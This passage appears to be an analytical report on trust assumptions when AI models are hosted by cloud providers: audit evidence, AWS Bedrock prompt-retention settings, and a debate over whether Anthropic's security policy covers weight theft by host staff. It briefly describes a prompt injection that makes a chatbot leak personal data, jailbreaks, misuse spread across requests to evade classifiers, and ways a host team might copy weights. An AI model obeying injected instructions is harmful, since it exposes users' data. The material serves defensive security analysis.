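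A defender of the framework could reply that the rule applies to activities, and that a layer contains many of them. CoSAI's best example supports this reply. It describes a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, here to make a chatbot reveal personal data. The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility, the platform provider for keeping tenants apart, the application developer for checks on inputs and access to data, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. Because each company has a different job, an investigator can ask which job went wrong.

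The framework therefore works better as a method than as a finished table. The hospital could write its own rows, such as "delete abuse-review copies of prompts" or "check the weights before loading them", put one company's name beside each, and get that company to agree. CoSAI leaves penalties and remedies to contracts and regulation, so the hospital's list is not binding until it appears in a contract.

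### A name beside a task is not evidence

Suppose the hospital finishes this work, and AWS accepts responsibility for deleting abuse-review copies within 30 days. The hospital now knows who is accountable for the deletion, and has turned a task that nobody owned into a specific trust assumption. But the deletion software could still have a fault that the table would not reveal.

Naming a control's owner in a responsibility table can prevent a failure in which each company thinks the other is doing the job. It does little when the owner tries and fails, or stops trying. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) similarly describes the assignment of responsibility as "necessary but not sufficient" and asks for structured proof from third parties.

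Some provider statements go further than assigning a task and claim that a control works. AWS writes that its infrastructure prevents unauthorised access to model weights by infrastructure operators or customers. This claim is more useful than a name in a responsibility table, but the hospital still has only AWS's word for it. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* adds that outside auditors regularly test the effectiveness of AWS's security.

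CoSAI also relies on audits. It suggests asking a cloud or platform provider for a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and commitments about incidents. It suggests asking a model provider for model documentation, training-data documentation, bias evaluations, adversarial testing results and a list of software components. The second list includes little about how the company stores prompts. When Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's machines, a customer who classes Anthropic only as a model provider could receive everything on that list without learning who can read its prompts.

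### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes its system and the controls it uses to meet a set of general criteria. An independent accounting firm examines the description and controls and gives an opinion. The criteria have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 2 examination normally includes security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

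A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, one control might require a manager to approve access to production systems. In a Type I examination, the auditor looks at the rule and how the company has set it up. In a Type II examination, the auditor also picks people who received access during the period and looks for the approvals.

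Type II reports are useful largely because they list the auditor's tests and their results, including where a control failed. An auditor may find several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion if the company met the criteria overall, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

The company's description of the system also lists controls that it assumes its customers will operate. A model service might assume that its customers protect their access keys, remove former employees' permissions and choose suitable logging settings. The company's controls may meet the criteria only if customers do these things. If the hospital has left an old key in a public code repository, a clean report on the model service gives it little assurance.

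Most companies under audit depend on subcontractors, and SOC 2 has two ways to handle this. Under the inclusive method, the company's system description includes the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them too, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the description names the subcontractor's services, but the auditor does not examine its controls. The company lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor's opinion depends on that assumption.

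A carve-out is thus a trust assumption that somebody has written down for the customer. It's often sensible, because AWS could hardly let in a separate auditor for every company that builds on it, and one thorough examination of its data centres is better than thousands of repetitive ones. But the arrangement only works if someone also reads the carved-out provider's own audit report.

### ISO certificates and inherited controls in FedRAMP

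ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company decides which part of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and reviews how well they work. It must compare those controls with a reference list (93 controls in the 2022 edition) and justify any it leaves out. An outside body audits this management system and issues the certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the auditor checks the system each year.

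ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. Its scope includes roles, risk assessment and the effects of AI systems on people. CoSAI suggests that its framework can help companies meet the standard's requirement to assign roles and responsibilities.

For the hospital, an ISO certificate is decent evidence that the host has a process for deciding how long to keep prompts. It's much weaker evidence that the host deletes them on time, because the certificate doesn't come with the test results found in a Type II report. The hospital should at least check that the certificate's scope includes the managed model service. It can also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the host chose and explains its exclusions.

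FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Its established process uses a catalogue of controls from NIST, with more demanding sets for more sensitive systems. In this respect it is stricter than SOC 2, which lets each company design its own controls to meet general criteria.

A software vendor that builds on an approved cloud can inherit some of the cloud's controls. If the cloud's guards, locks and backup power are already approved, the vendor cites that approval and the vendor's assessor doesn't inspect the building again. Inheritance works well for buildings because the vendor has no control over them. Storage is harder because the cloud may encrypt a bucket correctly while the vendor lets too many employees read it. If the vendor marks all of storage security as inherited, the vendor's permissions may go unchecked.

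Approval also applies to particular services, so a customer can't assume that it covers everything a cloud company offers. For example, Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS outside the AWS security boundary, so an audit of Bedrock would be poor evidence about how Anthropic handles prompts sent to that platform.

### Following one chain

Suppose the hospital stops building its own software and buys a discharge-letter application. The application vendor sends each letter to a model service, whose operator rents machines from a cloud provider. All three companies have clean SOC 2 Type II reports. The details are invented, but each report is typical.

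| Company | What its auditor tested | What its report assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Staff access, software changes, yearly review of suppliers | The model service deletes prompts after 30 days |
| Model service | Staff access, software changes, response to attacks | The cloud provider protects its buildings and wipes retired disks |
| Cloud provider | Access to buildings, wiping of retired disks | Its customers delete their own data when they no longer need it |

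Nobody has tested whether the model service deletes prompts after 30 days. The vendor carved the model service out of its own audit and assumed that it would. The model service's operator chose an examination that covered only the security category, and its auditor didn't test scheduled deletion, which belongs more naturally under confidentiality or privacy. The cloud provider's auditor tested how disks are handled at the end of their life, but a prompt could stay on a working disk for years before then.

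The vendor's auditor did test the yearly review of suppliers, but this test might only establish that an employee obtained the model service's report and signed a form. A careless employee could do both after reading only the favourable opinion, without noticing that the report doesn't cover deletion.

An inclusive report could close the gap if the vendor's auditor tested deletion at the model service. It would be easier to match each assumption in one report with a test in the next. The vendor assumes deletion after 30 days, so the hospital should look in the model service's report for a test of deletion within that period. The hospital has no contract with the model service and may not be able to get the report, so it may have to ask the vendor to look.

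An audit report can also miss recent changes. If the model service's audit period ended in March and the service added a new store for prompts in June, the report doesn't cover that store. Companies often issue a letter to cover the months since their last audit, but the letter comes from management and involves no new testing.

### What an auditor's sample can show

Auditors can't examine everything that happened in a year, so for controls that people perform often, they usually get a list of events and check some of them. Suppose a host granted employees access to its weight storage 2,000 times in a year, and 40 of those grants (2%) had no proper approval. An auditor who checked a random sample of 25, a common size, would miss all 40 about 60% of the time. Even with a sample of 60, the auditor would miss them all about 29% of the time.

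If all 25 sampled grants are in order, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%. The test is still useful because a clean result makes it unlikely that managers routinely ignore the approval rule, and a company that expects the test has a reason to keep its records in order. But a single grant to a thief could be enough to lose the weights, and if there were one among the 2,000 grants, the sample would have a 1.25% chance of including it.

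Automated controls need less sampling. If software encrypts every new file the same way, an auditor may check one example and then examine how the host controls changes to the software. This is good evidence that encryption was on, but it doesn't show who used the key, and the host has to decrypt the weights to run the model anyway.

An auditor can reasonably test who has permission to read the storage that holds the weights, whether managers approved those permissions, and whether anyone reviews the access logs. These tests can't establish that nobody has copied the weights, and neither can an inventory, because copying leaves the original file in place. An auditor could also check the weights on selected machines against a fingerprint supplied by the developer. A match would be strong evidence that those machines held the right model at that moment, but a customer shouldn't assume that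 a SOC 2 examination included this test.

An auditor can choose prompts that should no longer be stored and search for them. This is probably the most useful test the hospital could find in a report. However, the auditor can search only the stores listed in the host's description of its system and any others the auditor discovers. If engineers copied some prompts elsewhere to investigate a fault and forgot to delete the copies, every search of the listed stores could find nothing.

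### Are audits just checklists?

Critics of security audits complain that companies learn to pass them without becoming much safer. The company chooses the scope, pays the auditor and often designs the controls. Staff may spend their time collecting screenshots of approvals instead of looking for ways to break in, and attackers can exploit weaknesses that the audit criteria don't cover. Attackers have breached companies that had passed their audits.

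Although much of this is true, audits are still useful. An auditor can interview a host's staff and inspect internal records, which the hospital will never be able to do. Many security failures are also routine oversights, such as a former employee keeping a working password or nobody trying to restore a backup until they need it. Checklists are good for finding these problems because people forget routine jobs, and a yearly audit forces them to check.

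Security Boulevard argues that SOC reports gave providers, customers and auditors a common language, and made it possible to govern cloud business software at scale. That seems plausible, because without a standard report, a small hospital would have to send its own questionnaire and hope that a large cloud company answered it. A standard report lets the hospital read the results of tests that larger customers have also demanded. An accounting firm that signs a false report risks its licence and its reputation, so its opinion is more credible than the host's own description.

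Audit evidence is therefore strongest for a control that operates often, leaves records and appears in the report's scope. It is weaker for a rare theft by a skilled insider, and a customer has none for a store that the report leaves out. Better checklists would help with omissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's newer *AI Controls Matrix* at least has a domain for model security, though it describes the first level of the alliance's assurance scheme as a self-assessment.

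The alliance is also preparing controls for catastrophic AI risks, and independent assessors will be able to test these controls in working systems. According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), the alliance planned to develop the testing methods by the end of 2026 and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Until customers can get results from such assessments, a hospital concerned about weights or retained prompts will have to search general security reports for the few relevant tests.

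## What cloud providers say they store, read and share

Where no auditor has tested whether a host deletes prompts, customers mostly have to rely on the host's documentation. This is better evidence than it may seem, because the host's engineers know things that outsiders can't find out, and a large company that publishes a specific falsehood about customer data invites lawsuits. But a company can change its documentation overnight. In April 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that it didn't store their prompts and that no person saw them. In June, it told them that its newest Claude model required storage and human review, and that their data would leave AWS. By September, it had withdrawn the statement about data leaving AWS. A threat model that cites "AWS documentation" without a date could be relying on any of these accounts.

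### Keeping developers and operators out

AWS keeps developers' models on Bedrock in closed accounts called Model Deployment Accounts, with a separate one for each developer in every region where it offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software there. This is a good reason to think that a developer can't take a hospital's letters on its own. But it doesn't stop AWS from handing the letters over, which AWS asked customers to permit in June.

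Access by AWS's own staff is a separate problem. Bedrock's older safeguard was least privilege, which gives each operator only the access a job needs, for as long as the job takes, and logs that access. Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine, is supposed to remove operator access altogether. Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, described this "zero operator access" design in an AWS post of 23 December 2025, and customers are unlikely to get a more direct account.

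AWS says Mantle has none of the usual tools for logging in to a remote machine, such as Secure Shell or a serial console, and staff administer it through automation and restricted interfaces. Mantle accepts only software updates with a valid signature. Remote attestation covers the parts that handle model weights and prompts, but the post doesn't describe a way for Bedrock customers to check the measurements themselves.

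Even if AWS built all this as described, the people who write and sign the updates could still use one to copy prompts elsewhere. The hospital now has to trust a smaller group and its review process instead of many operators. That's a real improvement, but the post doesn't explain how the review works.

Liguori's December post also covers only one route into Bedrock, a call to the `bedrock-mantle` address. AWS began recommending the other address, `bedrock-runtime`, for new applications on 15 August 2026, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. AWS now claims zero operator access for all of Bedrock, but without the same engineering detail. A hospital using `bedrock-runtime` should ask whether everything in the post applies to that address.

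The post doesn't discuss stored fine-tuned weights or customer-managed keys, either. Other documentation shows that hosts at least test customers' fine-tuned models. In April, AWS warned that customers might have to pay for a fine-tuning job that failed because the model's responses broke the original developer's terms. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses and logs only whether each one may be deployed. Microsoft also offers a second layer of encryption under a customer's own key, but it may not be available for some preview features.

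### What AWS changed in 2026

In mid-April, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* said that Bedrock didn't share this data or store prompts or replies, and that no human had access to them. AWS gave the same account on its abuse-detection page on 23 April, where it described the checks as fully automated. But it reserved the right to give developers anonymised scores from its classifiers, so information derived from prompts could still reach them.

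AWS changed its terms for Bedrock before it changed the product. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, compared the AWS Service Terms of 29 May with those of 1 June. The May version mentioned automated abuse detection but no storage period. The June version allowed AWS to store Bedrock inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations, and did not limit this to particular models. Both versions extended Bedrock's abuse detection to other AWS products that use Bedrock, including HealthScribe and Connect Health. A hospital using one of these products could therefore come under these terms without calling Bedrock itself.

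When Claude Fable 5 arrived on 9 June, customers had to select a retention mode called `provider_data_share` to use it. AWS explained that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But in a shorter notice that month, AWS (2026) described Bedrock as keeping data within AWS.

In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the security research firm Securosis noted a similar conflict between the two companies' accounts. It reported that Anthropic's support article placed the retained copies in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both accounts could be true if the copies sat on AWS disks and Anthropic's reviewers read them there. That would satisfy a rule about where data is stored but break a promise about who can see it, so a threat model needs separate assumptions about storage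 location and access.

The June documentation was inconsistent about older models. On 16 June, AWS wrote that nothing had changed for models released before Fable 5. Further down the same page, it used Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS retains, then wrote that an Opus 4.8 response would not be retained when the model stood in for Fable 5. The current version lists Opus 4.8 as a model that permits zero retention.

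By then nobody could use Fable 5, because Anthropic had asked AWS on 12 June to revoke access for all users in response to a US export control directive. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the model's return to 1 July. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that sharing stayed on for customers who had enabled it during those first three days, unless they turned it off.

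Later in the summer, AWS replaced the sharing arrangement with a new mode, `aws_review`, which lets AWS keep and review prompts without passing them to the developer. AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention* for its European Sovereign Cloud still omitted the mode on 31 July, which suggests that it came later, although reference pages can lag behind a product. The contract gives firmer dates. ConductAtlas found a clause about transferring content to Anthropic in the terms of 20 August but not in those of 1 September. On 1 September, AWS also launched Fable 5.1 with `aws_review` and named "Amazon personnel" as the reviewers.

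AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a legacy mode and says that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today". It is unclear whether AWS passed any prompts to Anthropic over the summer. A hospital that used Fable 5 then should ask both companies, because the September policy change would not have removed any copies already made.

The new retention rules would also have been easy to miss. As of 31 August, the Bedrock guide's document history, where AWS lists "important changes", included a corrected code sample but not these rules.

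### A no-access claim with exceptions

By 4 November, AWS was describing Bedrock's zero operator access as "subject to" the abuse checks for particular models. The answer to "does AWS keep my prompts?" now depends on which model receives them:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's models, except the gpt-oss family | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
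| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and AWS reviewers |

For every model, AWS makes an exception for images it flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, which it may store, review and report to the authorities. Most customers will never encounter this, but a children's hospital that sends clinical photographs to a model could have images flagged by mistake.

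The December claim about Mantle may still be literally true, because AWS could run Fable on machines that no operator can log in to and still write a copy of each exchange to a separate store that reviewers can read. If it does, a customer that wants to keep its letters private gains little from the login restriction. AWS has described Mantle's access controls in some detail, but its abuse-detection page has no comparable account of the store. A customer could ask AWS how many people can open the store and who approves each access.

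It is unclear which Fable requests humans may review on AWS and how long AWS stores prompts. On its abuse-detection page, AWS limits human review of Fable to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but on its data-retention page it reserves the right to review "any request". Perhaps AWS reviews only flagged traffic in practice but permits itself to review more, in which case a cautious customer should assume that any request could be reviewed. AWS also promises to keep Fable prompts for up to 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for Fable on every cloud, requires at least 30, so both can be true only if AWS keeps each prompt for exactly 30 days.

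The contract permits more than the documentation describes. Since June, the Service Terms have allowed AWS to store prompts for any Bedrock model, and by August they also allowed AWS to review those prompts after detecting a potential violation. The documentation limits these practices to a few models. The hospital can reasonably believe the documentation about what AWS does now, but AWS could extend retention to Opus without amending the contract. An explicit retention setting gives the hospital some protection against that.

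### How the settings resolve

Bedrock's retention modes form a scale of permission:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

Under `none`, AWS writes no prompts or replies to durable storage. Under `default`, each model's own policy applies. A customer can set a mode for a project (a subdivision of an account) or for the whole account in one region. A fifth value, `inherit`, applies the mode set at the next level up.

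To find the effective mode, Bedrock looks at the project, then the account, then the model's default, and takes the first value that isn't `inherit`. It then compares that mode with the minimum the model requires. Fable's minimum is `aws_review`, so the cases work out like this:

| Project | Account | Effective mode | A call to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | `none` | `none` | AWS refuses it |
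| `inherit` | `aws_review` | `aws_review` | AWS answers and keeps a copy |
| `none` | `aws_review` | `none` | AWS refuses it |
| `aws_review` | `none` | `aws_review` | AWS answers and keeps a copy |
| `inherit` | `inherit` | Model's default | AWS refuses it |

The fourth row needs the most attention because an account setting of `none` applies only to projects that have no setting of their own. Anyone with permission to create or change a project could still open it to Fable.

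A more permissive mode doesn't cause every model to retain data. If the hospital sets `aws_review` and calls Opus 4.8, AWS still keeps nothing, because Opus permits `none`. The mode limits what the customer will accept, and each model's policy determines whether data is retained within that limit.

A new account starts on `inherit`, not `none`, so each model's default applies until someone changes the setting. For Fable this is harmless because AWS refuses the call. For an OpenAI model that keeps flagged traffic, the hospital may have accepted retention without anyone choosing a setting. The setting also covers only one region, so a team that sets `none` in Ireland and later starts using Stockholm has to set it again there.

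Projects exist only at the `bedrock-mantle` address, which Bedrock's prompt logging doesn't cover. A hospital that wants to allow Fable for one harmless job, such as drafting public leaflets, can therefore confine the permission to a Mantle project and go without the log, or use `bedrock-runtime` and keep the log but extend the permission to the whole account in that region. Drafting the leaflets from a separate AWS account would avoid both problems.

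### Enforcing "none" across an organisation

A large hospital group may have dozens of AWS accounts, and it can't rely on every engineer to remember the fourth row. AWS lets an organisation attach a service control policy, a rule that limits what its member accounts may do. The policy for zero retention amounts to this:

> Deny any request to change an account's retention mode, create a project or update a project, if the requested mode is not `none`.

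The organisation needs a second rule of the same kind for the setting that governs `bedrock-runtime`. A looser version blocks only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`. It suits an organisation that can accept storage for automated checks but can't let people read its content.

These policies block future changes but don't alter existing settings. AWS's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns that new accounts start on `inherit`, so an administrator has to set `none` in each account before or immediately after attaching the policy. Otherwise, the policy could lock in the setting it was meant to prevent. AWS provides scripts to change the setting and check the result, and estimates that checking 75 accounts in one region twice a day would cost $4.50 a month.

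The simplest script covers only one region and only the `bedrock-runtime` side. The checking script accepts `inherit` for an account's Mantle setting, so an account could pass the check while still following each model's default. A hospital that needs zero retention should change the checking script to require `none` for that setting too.

Monitoring is a useful second safeguard, but Securosis found a gap in it. Changes made through Mantle appear in AWS's audit trail under a different source name from other Bedrock changes. A security tool that watches only the older name would miss someone turning on retention.

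Once the hospital has allowed retention, AWS keeps each copy in the region that processed the request, and none of these settings changes that. At launch, Fable 5.1 was available on Bedrock only through US or global routing profiles. A European hospital using the global profile could therefore have had copies of its letters stored on another continent, even if it had configured everything in Europe.

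### Microsoft Foundry and Google Vertex AI

Microsoft says its staff may read some of the prompts sent to models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Automated systems look for signs of abuse, and by default Microsoft may select a sample of a customer's prompts for review if the activity looks suspicious. AI models usually review the sample first, and people follow up where necessary. Microsoft keeps each customer's text separate while it awaits human review.

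Microsoft describes its human review in unusually specific terms. Reviewers are authorised employees who use secured workstations, retrieve prompts by request number, and need a team manager's approval each time. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are based there too. AWS's claim about Mantle is stronger, but Microsoft's may be easier to audit because approvals leave records that an auditor can sample.

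Approved customers can turn off this storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and if it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft's page ends with a dated change log, which customers can use to see roughly when an old assumption stopped being true. For example, the entry for 18 November 2024 covers the introduction of AI reviewers.

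Claude in Foundry follows different rules because Anthropic runs it and processes the data, even on Microsoft's machines:

| Arrangement | Operator | Data processor | Text kept to detect abuse | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-hosted models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged content | Anthropic |
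| Claude Fable in Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Anthropic | All traffic, for at least 30 days by default | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS |

InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* reports that flagged content can leave Azure for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, and that Claude had no European data zone at launch. Customers could use an address in Sweden, but the "Global Standard" deployment behind it allowed processing anywhere. One practitioner reported that a client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because of these data arrangements. Another wrote that OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved.

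Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on Vertex AI, so a promise to keep prompts from the developer would mean nothing, and the hospital should ask which Google teams can read them. Anthropic's rules apply to Claude on Google's cloud. Anthropic lists Google's platform among those where Fable prompts are stored for at least 30 days by default. It said this affected only organisations that had been using Claude without retention, including through Google, and that they had to change their settings before using the new models. The hospital shouldn't assume that Google, like AWS, reviews the text itself. It needs Google to state who holds the copies and who reads them.

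### Why developers want the prompts

Anthropic argues for retention on the grounds that some misuse can't be seen in a single exchange. An attacker can build malicious software by asking for one harmless-looking function at a time, across many requests. A classifier that scores each request and then discards it may pass every one. With a month of traffic, a reviewer could see what the functions do together. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* quotes Anthropic as also hoping to catch new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and reduce false alarms. Anthropic also promised to log all human access to the data and not to train models on it.

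OpenAI agrees that risks in more capable models often emerge only over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). However, it was testing a system that would look for signs of these risks without showing OpenAI the text. The data would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI but encrypted with the customer's keys, and OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal.

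Many customers thought Anthropic was asking too much. Securosis argued that Bedrock's main value was its neutrality between companies and model developers, and that AWS had given this up without warning security teams. One healthcare customer quoted by InfoQ had a business associate agreement with AWS but none with Anthropic. US law requires this contract before another company handles patient data. Even Microsoft, which sells Fable through Foundry, limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention policy. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years, so "30-day retention" understates the risk.

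AWS is a US company, so its European customers already faced the risk that it might have to give their data to the US government under the CLOUD Act. Critics worried that Anthropic, also a US company, might have to do the same. The change would add a stored copy to hand over and a second company that might receive the order. The move to `aws_review` removed the second company but kept the copy.

That compromise probably makes detection harder. If AWS reviews only Bedrock traffic and an attacker spreads requests across Bedrock, Foundry and Google's cloud, each reviewer may see too few of them to notice a clear pattern. Anthropic would have had a better chance of spotting the attack with all the prompts in one place, but that collection would also have been a much more attractive target for thieves.

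Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers and the three big cloud companies, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own keys, and automated systems check them there. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This should catch an employee misusing the hospital's account, if the hospital has someone to deal with the alerts. It would do much less against a customer that was itself the attacker, so it makes sense that Anthropic restricts the program to eligible organisations.

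Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable on Bedrock internally with zero retention. This exemption weakens any claim that Anthropic needs every customer's prompts, although Anthropic can reasonably worry less about an established bank than about an unknown account. Under AWS's November terms, the exemption ends after 31 December 2026, and AWS will then keep all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS planned to let them hold that data in their own storage under their own keys. A hospital that relies on the exemption needs to find out before January whether that option is working, or stop sending patient letters to Fable.

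## How a model developer treats the clouds that hold its weights

Anthropic keeps copies of Claude's weights on machines that other companies own, and it has publicly committed to protecting those weights from theft. In November 2025, a public argument began over whether that commitment covers theft by people who work for the cloud companies.

### Who counts as an attacker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 applies, for example, to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

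The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

A footnote to "internal employees" narrows that group. Anthropic promises strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. The promise excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The labels are misleading because they describe access rather than skill, so a junior technician with a login on the right server counts as sophisticated.

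Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic also said that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. However, a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards.

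The standard also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in a third party's environment, even if that party's safeguards differ. Anthropic therefore can't leave security in a host's data centre entirely to the host. But the list of attackers stays the same there, so the requirement doesn't settle whether a host's employee counts as an insider.

### Habryka's argument

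Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the policy did cover the hosts and that Anthropic probably couldn't keep its promise. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic has promised to protect ASL-3 weights from corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
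2. The weights sit in many ordinary data centres that those companies own.
3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of those companies could get virtually unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.
5. So Anthropic is probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka inferred the second premise from the long list of regions where customers can use Claude. The inference works well for Bedrock, since AWS keeps developers' models in its own accounts in every region where it offers the service, but less well for Microsoft, because Anthropic serves some of the Claude models in Foundry from its own infrastructure. In a postscript, Habryka said he suspected, but was not confident, that Microsoft's weaker data-centre security had exposed the weights to many more attackers.

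For the third premise, Habryka suggested that a team could alter the access logs, or redirect the setup of a new machine to hardware it controlled. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in these buildings. The fourth premise relies on how hard it is to protect a computer's memory from someone with physical access to it. Anthropic had published a paper on confidential inference, which uses hardware to protect a running model, but Habryka thought most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice. Both premises are plausible, but no one in the discussion described a test of either.

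He also thought that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not among the ten or so excluded non-state groups, because this theft wouldn't require unknown software flaws and because a list that included Amazon and Google would soon run well past ten. The first reason is weak, because the policy excludes groups capable of attacks that exploit unknown flaws, whatever method they use, and Google certainly employs people who find such flaws. This exclusion might have been Anthropic's best defence, but its employees argued mainly from the definition of an insider.

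Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The standard requires the weights to be highly protected from any group in scope. A low chance of an attempt isn't evidence of that protection, though it would be a good reason for Anthropic to exclude its hosts from the standard.

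### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, with no exception for clouds. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's approval. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same standard and the same exclusion everywhere, but the exclusion makes the first answer much less reassuring.

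Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He thought it natural to count a partner's staff as insiders if they had authorised access. Such people are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, so stopping most opportunistic thieves seemed good enough to him. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

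Habryka objected that this definition would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and the readers he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. The footnote, however, concerns access to systems that process weights and doesn't mention authorisation. Karnofsky confirmed that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and said he didn't know why the footnote was worded differently.

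There were now three readings of the same policy, and they treat a host's staff differently:

| Person at a host | Habryka: only Anthropic's own people are insiders | The footnote as written, if host staff are insiders | Karnofsky: authorised access is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who can log in to machines running Claude but has no permission to read the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
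| Engineer with permission to handle the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Executive who could order a theft | In scope | Out of scope if able to get access to the machines | Unclear |

Karnofsky's reading restores much of Habryka's argument, because it requires Anthropic to protect the weights from the technician. Karnofsky guessed that the technician would find them quite difficult to steal, though he wasn't confident. He had the impression that Anthropic met the standard against such people, but he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought that many people at the hosts could steal the weights.

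The exchange therefore established Anthropic's position that its cloud copies get no exemption. It also showed that at least one person at Anthropic who publicly discussed the policy understood it differently from its text. It didn't establish how many people at the hosts have authorised access, whether executives are among them, or whether a technician could get the weights out. Only Anthropic and its hosts have the evidence on those questions.

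Habryka has the better reading of the policy. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the reason given in the changelog is that few employees could steal a model. That reason doesn't obviously extend to the staff of three other companies, which all develop their own AI models. His technical claim is harder to judge, and "probably" seems a little strong when nobody outside has seen the controls.

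His best suggestion for fixing the text was to exclude the major compute providers by name, and his next best was to stop using the word "insider" for their staff. Any developer could adopt the first suggestion by writing, for example, "We do not defend against a theft that senior management at our host has approved." Customers and investors might not like this, but they would know which trust assumption the developer had made.

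### RAND's five levels

The research organisation RAND proposed another scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Developers still use it, including in the current version of Anthropic's policy. RAND defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest kind of attack that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
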